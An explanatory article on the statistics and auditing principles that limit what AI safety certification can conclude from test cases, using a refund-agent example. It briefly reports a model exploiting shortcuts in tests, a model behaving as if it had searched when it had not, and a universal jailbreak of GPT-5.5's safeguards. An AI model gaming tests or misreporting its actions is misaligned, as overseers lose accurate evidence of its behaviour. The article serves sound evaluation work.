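# How the choice of test cases limits what an AI safety certification licenses

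## What does an AI safety certificate claim, and where do its test cases come in?

In an AI safety certificate, a certifier who has examined a finished AI system states that it is safe enough for some use. The certifier may work for a government institute, a testing company or the firm that built the system. Most of the evidence comes from tests, in which the certifier puts the system into a set of situations and judges how it responds to each. The certificate also covers situations the certifier didn't test, and the system will meet far more of those in use. How well the test results predict the system's behavior in them depends heavily on how the certifier chose which situations to test.

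Post-hoc certification means examining a finished system and then issuing a statement about its safety. The alternative is to guarantee safety in how the system is built, for example by proving mathematically that a payment program can never send more than a set sum. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. Certifiers therefore have no such rules to check and rely largely on tests.

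Certifiers cannot test everything. A general-purpose system accepts tasks in any combination, and *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives the example of solving an equation through poetry in Latin. The number of tests needed for a fixed level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways situations can vary. If conversations with a shop differ in only ten respects, each with four possible values, there are more than a million combinations.

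Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent handle refunds. When a customer writes in, the agent reads the order record and the shop's refund policy, then pays or declines. It has about 10 million of these conversations a year. A certifier runs 300 test conversations, about as many as the shop handles in 16 minutes. A test counts as failed if the agent pays a refund that the policy does not allow, and the certifier finds no failures.

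### Certifying a product and certifying a company

The firm that supplies the refund agent might also hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation handles AI. This certificate covers the firm's management system, not the refund agent. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) sets the rules for bodies that certify the management systems of organisations that provide, develop or use AI. DQS, a certification body, describes the procedure as a two-stage audit of the management system, followed by periodic surveillance after the certificate is issued.

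AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the standard focuses on organisational practices, while the EU's AI Act targets individual AI systems and product safety. BSI (2025), the UK's national standards body, lists technical assessment of the product and certification of the management system as separate services.

A management certificate has some bearing on the product. If the supplier reliably logs every change to the agent, the certifier has better grounds for believing that the version in use is the version that passed. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is no basis for estimating how often the agent pays out wrongly. Some proposals would have outsiders examine both management and product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), for example, calls for auditors to verify leading AI developers' safety claims and evaluate the developers'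 systems and practices. Test cases matter mainly for evaluating the product.

### The five parts of a certificate

A certificate about behaviour has five parts, even if its author doesn't state them all: the exact system version, the target population, the rule for selecting test cases, the rule for judging a response, and the claim.

The system version includes both the model and the setup in which it was tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls the exact system and test conditions the "configuration". This includes the harness, which is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. These details can change results substantially. In hacking tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance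 by up to 59%. For the refund agent, the version includes the model, its instructions, the text of the policy and the payment tool. If the shop rewrites the instructions a month after the tests, its customers will be using a configuration that the certifier did not test.

The target population is all the situations the certificate is meant to cover, weighted by how often they occur in use. Engineers call this weighting the operational profile. The same agent can have different failure rates under different weightings. Suppose the agent never errs with ordinary customers but gives in to one manipulative customer in ten. If 1% of conversations are manipulative, it fails in 0.1% of all conversations, or 10,000 a year. If more customers learn that manipulation can work and the share rises to 5%, the same agent fails 50,000 times a year.

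The selection rule is how the certifier picked the test cases from the target population or made them up. The 300 conversations might be a random draw from last month's traffic, or the certifier might have written them or taken them from the supplier. It also matters who chooses the cases and on what terms, since outside testers often work by arrangement with the developer, like the four groups that OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named in November 2026.

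The next element is the rule for judging a response. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. OpenAI recounts in the playbook that METR first estimated roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The model's behaviour was the same in both estimates. The refund certifier's rule counts only wrongful payments as failures, so an agent that refused every refund would pass all 300 conversations.

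The claim is the sentence the buyer reads. It should follow from the other four parts, but readers often cannot check whether it does. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state the claim, the content of the tests, the system tested, the budget, the methods used to draw out the behaviour, and the checks for distorted results. The recommended detail about the tasks, or their distribution, is enough to show what is being tested, but the list has no entry for how the evaluator chose them.

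### Four readings of 300 passes

To ask what a set of results licenses is to ask which statement the results support, and under which assumptions. This is a question about inference; whether a regulator will permit the shop to run the agent is another matter. The 300 passes have at least four readings, from weakest to strongest:

1. These 300 conversations passed.
2. Conversations like these pass.
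3. In use, the agent fails in fewer than 1% of conversations.
4. The agent never pays a refund that the policy does not allow.

The claim "These 300 conversations passed" requires only two assumptions beyond the data, that the records are honest and that the certifier judged each conversation correctly. It doesn't establish that the agent would pass the same conversations again, because language models often respond differently when given the same input twice. Burden therefore separates a single response from the average response over many attempts. An agent that mishandles a particular conversation one time in twenty will pass it on a single run 95% of the time.

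The meaning of "Conversations like these pass" depends on what "like" means. Suppose all 300 were in English and concerned clothing. A Portuguese conversation about a coat shares their topic but not their language, and the results alone don't show which of these affects the agent's behaviour. The certifier needs some reason to believe that the listed similarities are the ones that drive behaviour. Human intuition about difficulty is an uncertain guide. Burden considers a chess program that could defeat a world champion and yet lose to an amateur. People expect anyone who can do the first to manage the second, but this may not be true of a machine.

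The claim that the failure rate is below 1% allows for some failures, but it sets a numerical limit for the whole target population. To support it, the certifier must have drawn the 300 cases at random from that population. Statisticians can then calculate a zero-failure bound, the highest failure rate compatible, at a stated confidence, with a sample that contained no failures. The certifier must also assume that the reviewers missed nothing, that next year's customers will resemble this year's, and that the agent behaves in tests as it does at work. The test results don't show whether any of these conditions hold. They would look the same if the certifier had written the 300 conversations instead of sampling them, but the 1% figure would then have no basis.

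A "never" claim, by contrast, covers every conversation that any customer might start, including ones nobody has thought of. Passing tests, however many, can't establish that alone. The certifier would need a reason based on how the system works. For example, the payment tool might block any refund that doesn't comply with the policy, and an engineer might have shown that the agent has no other way to send money. The claim would then depend mainly on the engineer's argument, with the 300 conversations as a supporting check.

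A buyer who sees the word "passed" will tend to assume the third or fourth reading, because the buyer reasonably wants to know what will happen after the purchase. Burden argues that prediction is a core aspect of evaluation, since anyone who declares a system fit for purpose is predicting how it will perform on future instances of the task. Such a prediction depends on external validity, the extent to which a finding holds outside the conditions of the study.

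### Three uses of tests

Certifiers run tests for different purposes, and a good set of cases for one purpose can be a poor set for another.

Someone who wants to find faults should pick the cases most likely to make the system fail. For the refund agent, these might include a customer who poses as the shop's manager, or one who asks for the same refund twice in two languages. A single failure is enough to show that a fault exists. But if 30 of 300 such attacks succeed, the 10% failure rate applies only to the tester's attacks and doesn't estimate how often the agent fails with the public.

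To estimate the failure rate, the certifier needs test cases that represent ordinary use, including dull conversations. Such a sample is poor at finding rare faults. If one conversation in a thousand involves an attempt at manipulation, a random sample of 300 will contain no such attempt about 74% of the time. The certifier could then report 300 passes without having tested how the agent responds to manipulation.

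To show that a named safeguard works, a tester needs cases that reach it. For example, the shop's software might hold any refund above $200 until an employee approves it. A conversation about a $30 shirt, or about a $900 television where the agent declines the refund on its own, provides no evidence about the hold because the hold never has to operate. The tester has to get the agent to attempt refunds above $200, and should also try to get around the hold, for instance by asking for one large refund in five small parts.

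The strength of the attack also limits the claim. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 from helping with malicious hacking. They found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that worked across all the malicious requests OpenAI had provided, and built a custom harness to apply it repeatedly. OpenAI notes in its playbook that if they had tried only simple prompts, the results could have supported only a claim about resistance to simple prompts.

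OpenAI sorts evaluation claims slightly differently, by what a model can do, how well safeguards hold, and how models compare. The playbook expressly leaves open how outsiders should evaluate a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do without being pushed. That is a large gap for certification, since a claim about how often an agent pays out wrongly is partly a claim about propensity. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) does cover such behaviour. It divides the work into fixed tests for known risks, monitoring of models in training and deployment (with simulated deployment alongside), and adversarial auditing, in which testers actively search for problems. Of these methods, simulated deployment is closest to estimating a rate, and adversarial auditing is closest to finding faults.

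### OpenAI's definitions of a safety claim and a safety case

In September 2026 OpenAI published a document on what it wants from outside safety assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports two definitions from it that bear directly on what a certificate should contain. A safety claim is a specific, testable assertion about a model that is relevant to its safety. It should name the risks and conditions it covers, and its assumptions and limits. A safety case combines these claims into one structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of a given activity, and it has to state its assumptions, uncertainties and remaining risks.

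Safety engineers used the term "safety case" before AI developers did. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes their definition, "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that makes a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe for a given use. OpenAI's definition covers an activity rather than a system, which can be training or internal use as well as public release, and makes the remaining risk an explicit part of the document. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which followed later the same month, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power.

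OpenAI's definition of a safety claim requires more than "The refund agent passed 300 tests." A claim that meets it might state, at 95% confidence, that version 4.2 of the agent, with refunds above $200 held for an employee, pays out against policy in fewer than 1% of conversations like those the shop received between March and May. It would also state its assumptions: that the certifier drew the 300 conversations at random from that period's traffic, that reviewers caught every wrongful payment, that the agent behaved as it would have with real customers, and that customers keep asking for the same sorts of things. It would list organised fraud and later versions of the agent as exclusions.

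The certificate would also have to state the remaining risk. 300 passes cannot rule out a failure rate of just under 1%, which over 10 million conversations a year would mean nearly 100,000 wrongful payments. At up to $200 each, the loss could reach almost $20 million a year. The true loss may well be far smaller, or zero, but a shop owner would probably want to know about the larger figure before switching the agent on.

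## If every randomly drawn case passes, how much failure is ruled out?

A certifier can conclude the most when the test cases are drawn at random from the target population. Random selection keeps anyone from steering the test towards easy conversations, and it lets the certifier use probability theory to generalize from the tested conversations to the untested ones. Suppose the 300 refund conversations were drawn this way and the agent passed them all.

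Let p be the share of all conversations in which the agent would pay a refund against the policy. A randomly drawn conversation passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. For an agent that fails 5% of the time, 300 straight passes would be a freak result, with a probability of about two in ten million. At a failure rate of 0.5% they would be unremarkable, since such an agent gets through 300 conversations cleanly 22% of the time. To find the zero-failure bound, the certifier sets (1 − p)^n to 5%, the conventional cut-off for 95% confidence:

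(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 300, the bound is 0.99%. When p is small, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00, and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p for small p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed, 95% confidence | Clean cases needed, 99% confidence | Failures a year at that rate, in 10 million conversations |
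|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 500,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 1,000 |

The refund agent's 300 passes put it in the 1% row. The failure rate a certifier can rule out depends on how many conversations it tested, and hardly at all on how many the shop handles. A shop with 100,000 conversations a year needs the same 299 straight passes to rule out a 1% failure rate, though 1% there means only 1,000 failures a year.

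As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the 95% means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that a given agent has a 95% probability of being below 1%. Suppose suppliers submit 1,000 agents, of which 950 fail in 1% of conversations and 50 never fail. About 47 of the bad ones will pass 300 conversations by luck, along with all 50 good ones. Nearly half of the certified agents would then fail in 1% of conversations, despite being certified as below 1%.

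The same rule can reject good agents. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of what the claim allows, has a 26% chance of failing at least one conversation in 300. *Hypothesis Testing for Validation and Certification* (Scovel and Steinwart, 2018) treats certification as a statistical test with two error rates, one for accepting a bad system and one for rejecting a good one.

### When one or two conversations fail

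A single failure doesn't make the sample useless, but it does raise the bound. The certifier now looks for the failure rate at which the chance of seeing *at most one* failure in 300 is 5%:

(1 − p)^300 + 300 × p × (1 − p)^299 = 0.05

With one failure, the exact binomial limit is 1.57%, or about 157,000 failures a year. With two, it is 2.08%. Both limits are well above the failure rates in the sample, 0.33% and 0.67%. To keep the 1% claim, the certifier would need a sample of 473 conversations if one fails and 628 if two fail.

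The certifier should fix the sample size and the permitted number of failures before the test. Suppose an agent fails 1% of the time, and its supplier can make cosmetic changes and resubmit it without limit. In ten attempts, the agent has about a 40% chance of passing all 300 cases at least once. A buyer who sees only that passing run cannot tell it from a first attempt.

### What has to hold for the 1% figure

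The 1% figure rests on random draws, independent cases, an unchanged system and a correct judge.

Even a certifier with access to real traffic rarely has a random draw from all of it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI came closer than most in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They drew user messages uniformly from real ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. But they had to leave out business customers, temporary chats and any conversation with a file attached, and they say their estimates best represent the remaining traffic. Even small exclusions can raise the bound considerably. If 4% of the shop's customers attach a photo, and the certifier's software drops those conversations before the draw, the 300 passes provide no evidence about them. In the worst case the agent fails in all of them, and the bound for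 the whole shop rises from 1% to almost 5%.

Test cases are not independent when they are variations of the same scenario. Suppose the certifier wrote 30 templates, such as "customer claims the parcel never arrived", and produced ten prompts from each by changing names and products. An agent that handles one of the ten will probably handle the other nine, so the later prompts add little information. If the ten outcomes were independent, the variance of the number of failures would be ten times that of a single prompt. If the correlation between them is 0.5, each of the 90 ordered pairs of prompts adds half the variance of a single prompt, which raises the total from ten times to 55 times. Because the variance is 5.5 times as large, the 300 prompts carry roughly the information of 300/5.5, or 55, independent ones. For 55 prompts, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 5.3% on the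 failure rate.

That conversion is rough, because the exact answer depends on how failures cluster. The beta-binomial, a standard model of clustered failures, gives 3.4% for the same correlation. Under either calculation, the test no longer supports the 1% claim. The certifier also can't estimate the correlation from the test, since 300 identical results contain no variation to analyse. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks in AI agents, accounts for related cases by resampling its 76 source tasks as whole clusters when it calculates margins of error. This works only when some cases fail, because resampling a record with no failures always produces another record with no failures.

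Failures can also cluster in use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons, including that inputs that cause failures tend to lie close together, so a run of similar inputs can produce a run of failures, and that a first failure can corrupt the program's internal state. For language models, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, consider independence reasonable when each task starts in a fresh session, but not for long conversations or for agents whose memory or tools link one task to the next. Independence is therefore a reasonable assumption for the refund agent if it keeps nothing from one customer to the next, but if it keeps notes on past decisions, one bad decision could lead to others.

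The third assumption is that nothing changes after the test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows a reliability claim only if the tests used the same version of the software. The traffic has to stay the same too, and Williams and colleagues found that it often doesn't. In the median category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's adjustments during that time may explain part of this. The test environment can also differ from the real one. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which a larger sample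 would not have corrected.

Finally, the judge must recognise a failure. If reviewers catch only half of the wrongful payments, 300 apparent passes support a bound of 2%, because failures are recorded half as often as they occur. In the OpenAI study, about 700,000 sampled items and a perfect judge would give a zero-failure bound of 0.0004%. But the researchers were looking for *new* kinds of misbehaviour, and they assumed that their audit would reliably notice one only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. With these allowances, the lowest rate they could expect to detect was 0.00286%, almost seven times the zero-failure bound.

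A correct verdict can still leave out important information, such as the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study records of a safety monitor's failures that don't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms. They show that even deliberately cautious use of such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. A refund log has the same defect if it doesn't distinguish wrongful payments from wrongful refusals. Salako and Muhammad assume each verdict is correct, so mistakes by the judge would be a further problem.

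### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

Suppose the shop wants to be confident that the agent will make less than one wrongful payment a year on average. That is a rate of one in 10 million conversations, so by the rule of three the agent must get through 30 million test conversations without a failure, which is three years of the shop's traffic. In general, to show at 95% confidence that the expected number of failures over some period is below one, a certifier needs about three times as many failure-free tests as there will be uses in that period.

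A buyer can accept less assurance for a refund agent, but where a failure can kill many people, the required failure rates are far lower. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite the aviation requirement that a critical function such as flight control have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per hour of operation. Demonstrating this by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years of constant operation for one aircraft, or more than 300 years for a thousand.

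Butler and Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in 1993, as did Littlewood and Strigini. They concluded, as Zhao and colleagues put it, that some systems need to be so reliable that failure-free testing alone could never feasibly establish it. The argument also applies to less extreme targets. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that a self-driving car does no worse, its maker would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality and without changing the car in the meantime.

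### Adding what the certifier knew before the test

The limit applies to testing *alone*. Certifiers usually have other evidence, such as how engineers designed the system and how similar systems have fared. They can combine this evidence with the test results using Bayesian statistics, by stating a prior belief about the failure rate and updating it with the results. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence for that much detail. When the record contains few or no failures, the invented details can largely determine the result.

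Conservative Bayesian inference is designed to avoid this. Bishop and colleagues introduced the idea in 2011, and Strigini, Zhao, Salako and others have developed it since. The certifier states only a partial belief, for instance "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.01%". Many different priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that leads to the *least* confidence in the final claim. For a clean record, the worst case is easy to describe. All of the favourable 90% sits at exactly 0.01%, the highest rate that the belief allows. The other 10% sits just above the rate that the certifier wants to rule out, where a bad agent has the best chance of slipping through. If θ is the prior confidence, g the rate it refers to, and p the rate in the claim, then after n clean cases the confidence is at least:

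θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

For the refund agent, with g at 0.01% and p at 1%, a certifier who starts 90% confident reaches 95% after 76 passes and 99.4% after 300. One who starts 10% confident is at 69% after 300 passes and needs 517 to reach 95%. In the self-driving example, Zhao and colleagues assume 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, which reduces the required distance from 275 million miles to 69 million. With 10% prior confidence, it rises to 476 million.

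This is a gain, and it also solves the puzzle of the 1,000 submitted agents, since a certifier who knows that most submissions are poor can include that in the prior. But the gain comes entirely from the prior, which needs its own justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the track record of similarly verified systems, or on a simple safety mechanism that engineers can check by conventional means. For the shop, the obvious candidate is a payment tool that blocks refunds outside the policy, since engineers can't check the language model that way.

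If the prior belief concerns a failure rate of 0.01%, no number of clean tests can support a claim of a lower rate, so the refund certificate could never rule out 1,000 failures a year. The conservative method also requires much more testing after a failure. To support a claim of about 4 deaths per billion miles after one fatality, a conventional flat prior requires 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even with 90% prior confidence.

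These calculations still treat each mile or conversation as independent. Salako and Zhao relaxed that assumption and found that, unless the assessor starts with enough confidence, further success eventually lowers confidence in the system. A very long clean record fits a system that hardly ever fails, but also one whose failures come in rare, long bursts that the test happened to miss.

The calculation can also account for changes to the system. Suppose version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and the maker is 99% confident that version B is no less safe. According to Zhao and colleagues, B then needs to drive about 19 million miles without a fatality. If the maker is only 80% confident, B needs 170 million, more than A needed from scratch, because B no longer has a strong prior of its own. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends this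 approach to vehicles that move to a new environment, giving the old record partial weight.

### Measuring how close each pass came to failure

In a zero-failure bound, every pass counts the same, whether the agent firmly refused a wrongful refund or almost paid it. Two lines of AI research try to learn more from each case by measuring how close the system came to failing.

Levy and Perl propose a certificate in two stages. First, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs that the certificate covers. Then a tool called RoMA, with its extension gRoMA, calculates whether the system meets the target. RoMA starts from one input, such as a photo of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies at random, with different glare or noise. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores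 follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and, if they don't, tries to transform them to fit one. It uses the fitted curve to calculate the probability that a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure. gRoMA repeats this for a random selection of inputs in a category, averages the results and adds a margin of error calculated with Hoeffding's inequality.

The method is appealing because it can produce a tiny failure probability from a modest number of samples. Suppose the scores of 300 altered copies average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a failure means a score above 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and a normal curve puts about one case in a billion beyond it. But none of the 300 scores was close to the threshold. If one alteration in a thousand triggers quite different behaviour that results in failure, 300 copies will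 miss it 74% of the time. The scores will then still look normally distributed, but the true failure rate will be about a million times the calculated one. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method could falsely certify a system with a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

They report a check against exact counts for small networks of 300 neurons, used in aircraft collision avoidance. RoMA's probabilities were within 1% of the exact ones and took under 16 minutes to compute, while the exact method took hours. This is good evidence that the method can estimate ordinary failure rates, but it offers little support for a target of one in a billion, because an error of even a hundredth of 1% is 100,000 times larger than that. Under Hoeffding's inequality, gRoMA would also need more than two billion billion randomly selected inputs to get the margin of error down to one in a billion at 99% confidence.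 Levy and Perl use that target in their worked example, an automatic braking system, but the example only illustrates the procedure and includes no measurements.

The method is even harder to apply to language models. When researchers introduced random typing errors into text, the scores often failed the test for normality even after transformation. The estimates were still close to the true values (94.44% against 94.61% in one case), but the formal guarantee doesn't hold without normality. Levy and Perl suggest redefining the range of inputs until the scores pass the test, for example by replacing words with similar ones instead of misspelling them. The certificate might then cover variations that suit the statistics but not the typing errors that the shop's customers make. The method also excludes adversaries by design because it treats failures as random accidents, so it doesn't cover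 a customer who searches for the wording that gets a refund.

The second line of work forecasts rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, measure the chance that each query in a test set produces a harmful answer, its "elicitation probability". They take the ten highest values, convert each to −log(−log p), and plot these scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, gives reasons to expect roughly a straight line. They extend this line to predict the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries.

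Suppose one refund conversation in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing a wrongful payment, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. Extending the line through those two points would give a chance of at least 4.6% for one conversation in 10,000, and at least about 13% for one in 100,000. A certifier could give this warning without having seen a wrongful payment.

To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. Across these settings, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They also report that 86% of misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were that accurate. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted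 a curve to all the scores.

A factor of ten is a wide margin for a certificate, but it is useful for deciding whether to investigate further. The study's deployments were at most a thousand times the size of its test sets, and both came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when real users' questions differ from the test cases or when attackers adapt.

In a follow-up, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic, to predict how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. According to them, it works only if the line stays straight far beyond the data and the test set contains the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. Even when the test set is drawn at random, a dangerous kind of request can be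 too rare to turn up in the test but common enough to turn up in use, and the line then describes only the harmless requests that remain.

Their remedy is to retrain the model so that its worst failures *do* follow the line. In two artificial settings, a password-guarding game and a simple grid world with traps, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. Developers can use this remedy, but a certifier who examines a finished system cannot change whether its worst failures follow the line.

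Other researchers avoid extrapolation by making rare failures appear more often. In importance sampling, the tester draws failure-prone cases more often than they naturally occur, by a known factor, and then weights each result down to match its true frequency. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate for models that fail between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples, but these are probabilities of a harmful answer to one given query, not across a whole population of customers.

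The weak point of this method is that the tester needs to know how often each kind of input occurs in use to set the weights. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* by defining an artificial population of prompts with known probabilities. They can then estimate how often a model produces an extremely long answer, for example, with as few as 200 evaluations. They warn that the results are reference measures for comparing models, not rates in deployment. A shop could use them to choose between two refund agents, but not to budget for wrongful payments.

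## What can be concluded when the cases were picked by judgement?

AI safety testers seldom draw their cases at random. According to Williams and colleagues, developers preparing a release mostly use prompts written for testing, or real prompts selected for being difficult, severe or adversarial. A certifier of the refund agent might well write 300 conversations that seem important instead of drawing 300 from the shop's records.

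Financial auditors have faced this problem for decades. They can't check every invoice, they often have good reasons to check particular ones, and their standards contain rules about what they may conclude from the ones they chose.

### How auditing standards separate sampling from picking

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. Under its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, an auditor can test every item in an account, select specific items, or take an audit sample. Specific items are selected for a characteristic that interests the auditor, such as suspicious or unusual transactions, ones with a history of error, or all items above a certain amount. The results of testing them "cannot be projected to the entire population".

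Projection means extending a result from the examined items to all of them. In an example from *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on sampling, an auditor examines every twentieth item out of 1,000 and finds $3,000 of overstatements in those 50. Because the sample is a twentieth of the population, the auditor projects an overstatement of $60,000. If the auditor had picked the 50 most suspicious items, the result could not be multiplied by 20, because those 50 might contain every error in the account.

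The international standard on audit evidence, ISA 500, has the same three options. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) states the consequence more sharply in the UK version: testing specific items "does not provide audit evidence concerning the remainder of the population". Under this rule, a certifier who wrote 300 refund conversations and saw them all pass has evidence about only those 300. The wording may change, because the IAASB (2026), the board that writes the international standards, proposed a revision in August, the *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)*. Comments are due by December 15.

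Under IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish version of the audit sampling standard ISA 530, a procedure counts as sampling only if every item in the population has a chance of selection. Auditors may use "non-statistical" sampling, in which they rely on judgement to choose items that seem typical of the population. But only random selection lets them use probability theory to measure how far wrong the sample might be.

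### Sampling risk and the tolerable rate of deviation

Sampling risk is the risk that an auditor's conclusion from a sample differs from the one the same examination of every item would have produced. ISA 530 treats an overly favourable conclusion as the main concern because it can lead to a wrong audit opinion, whereas an overly unfavourable one usually just leads to extra work.

Larger samples reduce sampling risk but not non-sampling risk, which covers everything else that can mislead an auditor, such as using the wrong procedure or failing to recognise an error. The FRC classes the judgemental selection of specific items as non-sampling risk.

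Before testing a company's controls, the auditor also sets a tolerable rate of deviation, which is the highest share of deviations the auditor can accept without relying less on the control. If the control is that a manager signs every large payment, an unsigned payment is a deviation. In PCAOB's example, the tolerable rate is 5%. If the auditor finds no deviations in 60 items, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. This agrees with the zero-failure bound, which is 4.9% for 60 clean random draws. If there are two or more deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high. A population with a 5% deviation rate would produce two or fewer deviations in 60 items about 42% of the time, so finding two is weak evidence that the true rate is lower.

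Two further rules in ISA 530 would be useful to AI certifiers. Under the first, a selected item counts as a deviation if the auditor can't test it, for instance because the company has lost the paperwork. Suppose the certifier draws 300 conversations from all of the shop's traffic and then finds that its software can't open the 12 that include a photo. An auditor would record 12 failures, whereas a software tester might draw 12 replacements. Under the second, an auditor may treat an error as an anomaly, meaning that it doesn't represent the rest of the population, only in "extremely rare" circumstances and after extra work has provided a high degree of certainty. A supplier who dismisses a wrongful refund as a fluke would have to meet the same standard.

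### People who try to pick without bias

Haphazard selection lies between picking specific items and drawing at random. The auditor follows no structured technique but tries to avoid conscious bias, for example by not skipping items that are hard to find. AI certifiers do something similar when they scroll through the shop's logs and open whichever conversations look ordinary.

Hall, Herron and colleagues (2001), in *The Effectiveness of Increasing Sample Size...*, asked 142 participants to select haphazard samples from two populations, and found that they picked certain kinds of items too often. In their summary for practitioners, Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 22* (2001), they explain that the populations were simulated inventory bins and vouchers, and that the size and location of items influenced the choices.

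Some experts had recommended compensating for such bias by making haphazard samples up to twice as large. In one population, larger samples made no statistically significant difference to the bias, and in the other they reduced it by a small but statistically significant amount.

The participants were final-year accounting undergraduates, so practising auditors might do better. But Hall and colleagues suspect that people may be unable to ignore the visible features of the items, and professional experience might not change that. Picking from a list doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Haphazard Sampling* (2013) summarises three later experiments on lists, in which haphazard samples again differed from random ones.

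Hall and colleagues urged standard-setters to reconsider when to allow haphazard selection. More than twenty years later, the PCAOB still lists it as a way to obtain a representative sample when testing the items in an account. IAASA also permits it, though not for statistical sampling.

Nobody in these studies chose test cases for an AI system. The visible features of those cases would be different, and a certifier might favour conversations that are short, fluent and about one clear request. If the agent handles such conversations better than others, the test will make it look safer than it is.

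### How much a slight bias costs

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives an exact formula for the error that selection can cause in the measured failure rate. Suppose the shop handles N conversations in a year and the certifier selects n of them. For each of the N conversations, let R be 1 if the certifier selects it and 0 if not, and let G be 1 if the agent would fail in it and 0 if not. The average of R is then the share sampled, f = n/N, and the average of G is the true failure rate.

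The failure rate among the selected conversations is the average of R × G divided by the average of R. Subtracting the true rate gives the error:

error = avg(R × G)/f − avg(G) = [avg(R × G) − f × avg(G)]/f

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation ρ times their two standard deviations. Because R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing this by f leaves √((1 − f)/f), so:

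error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

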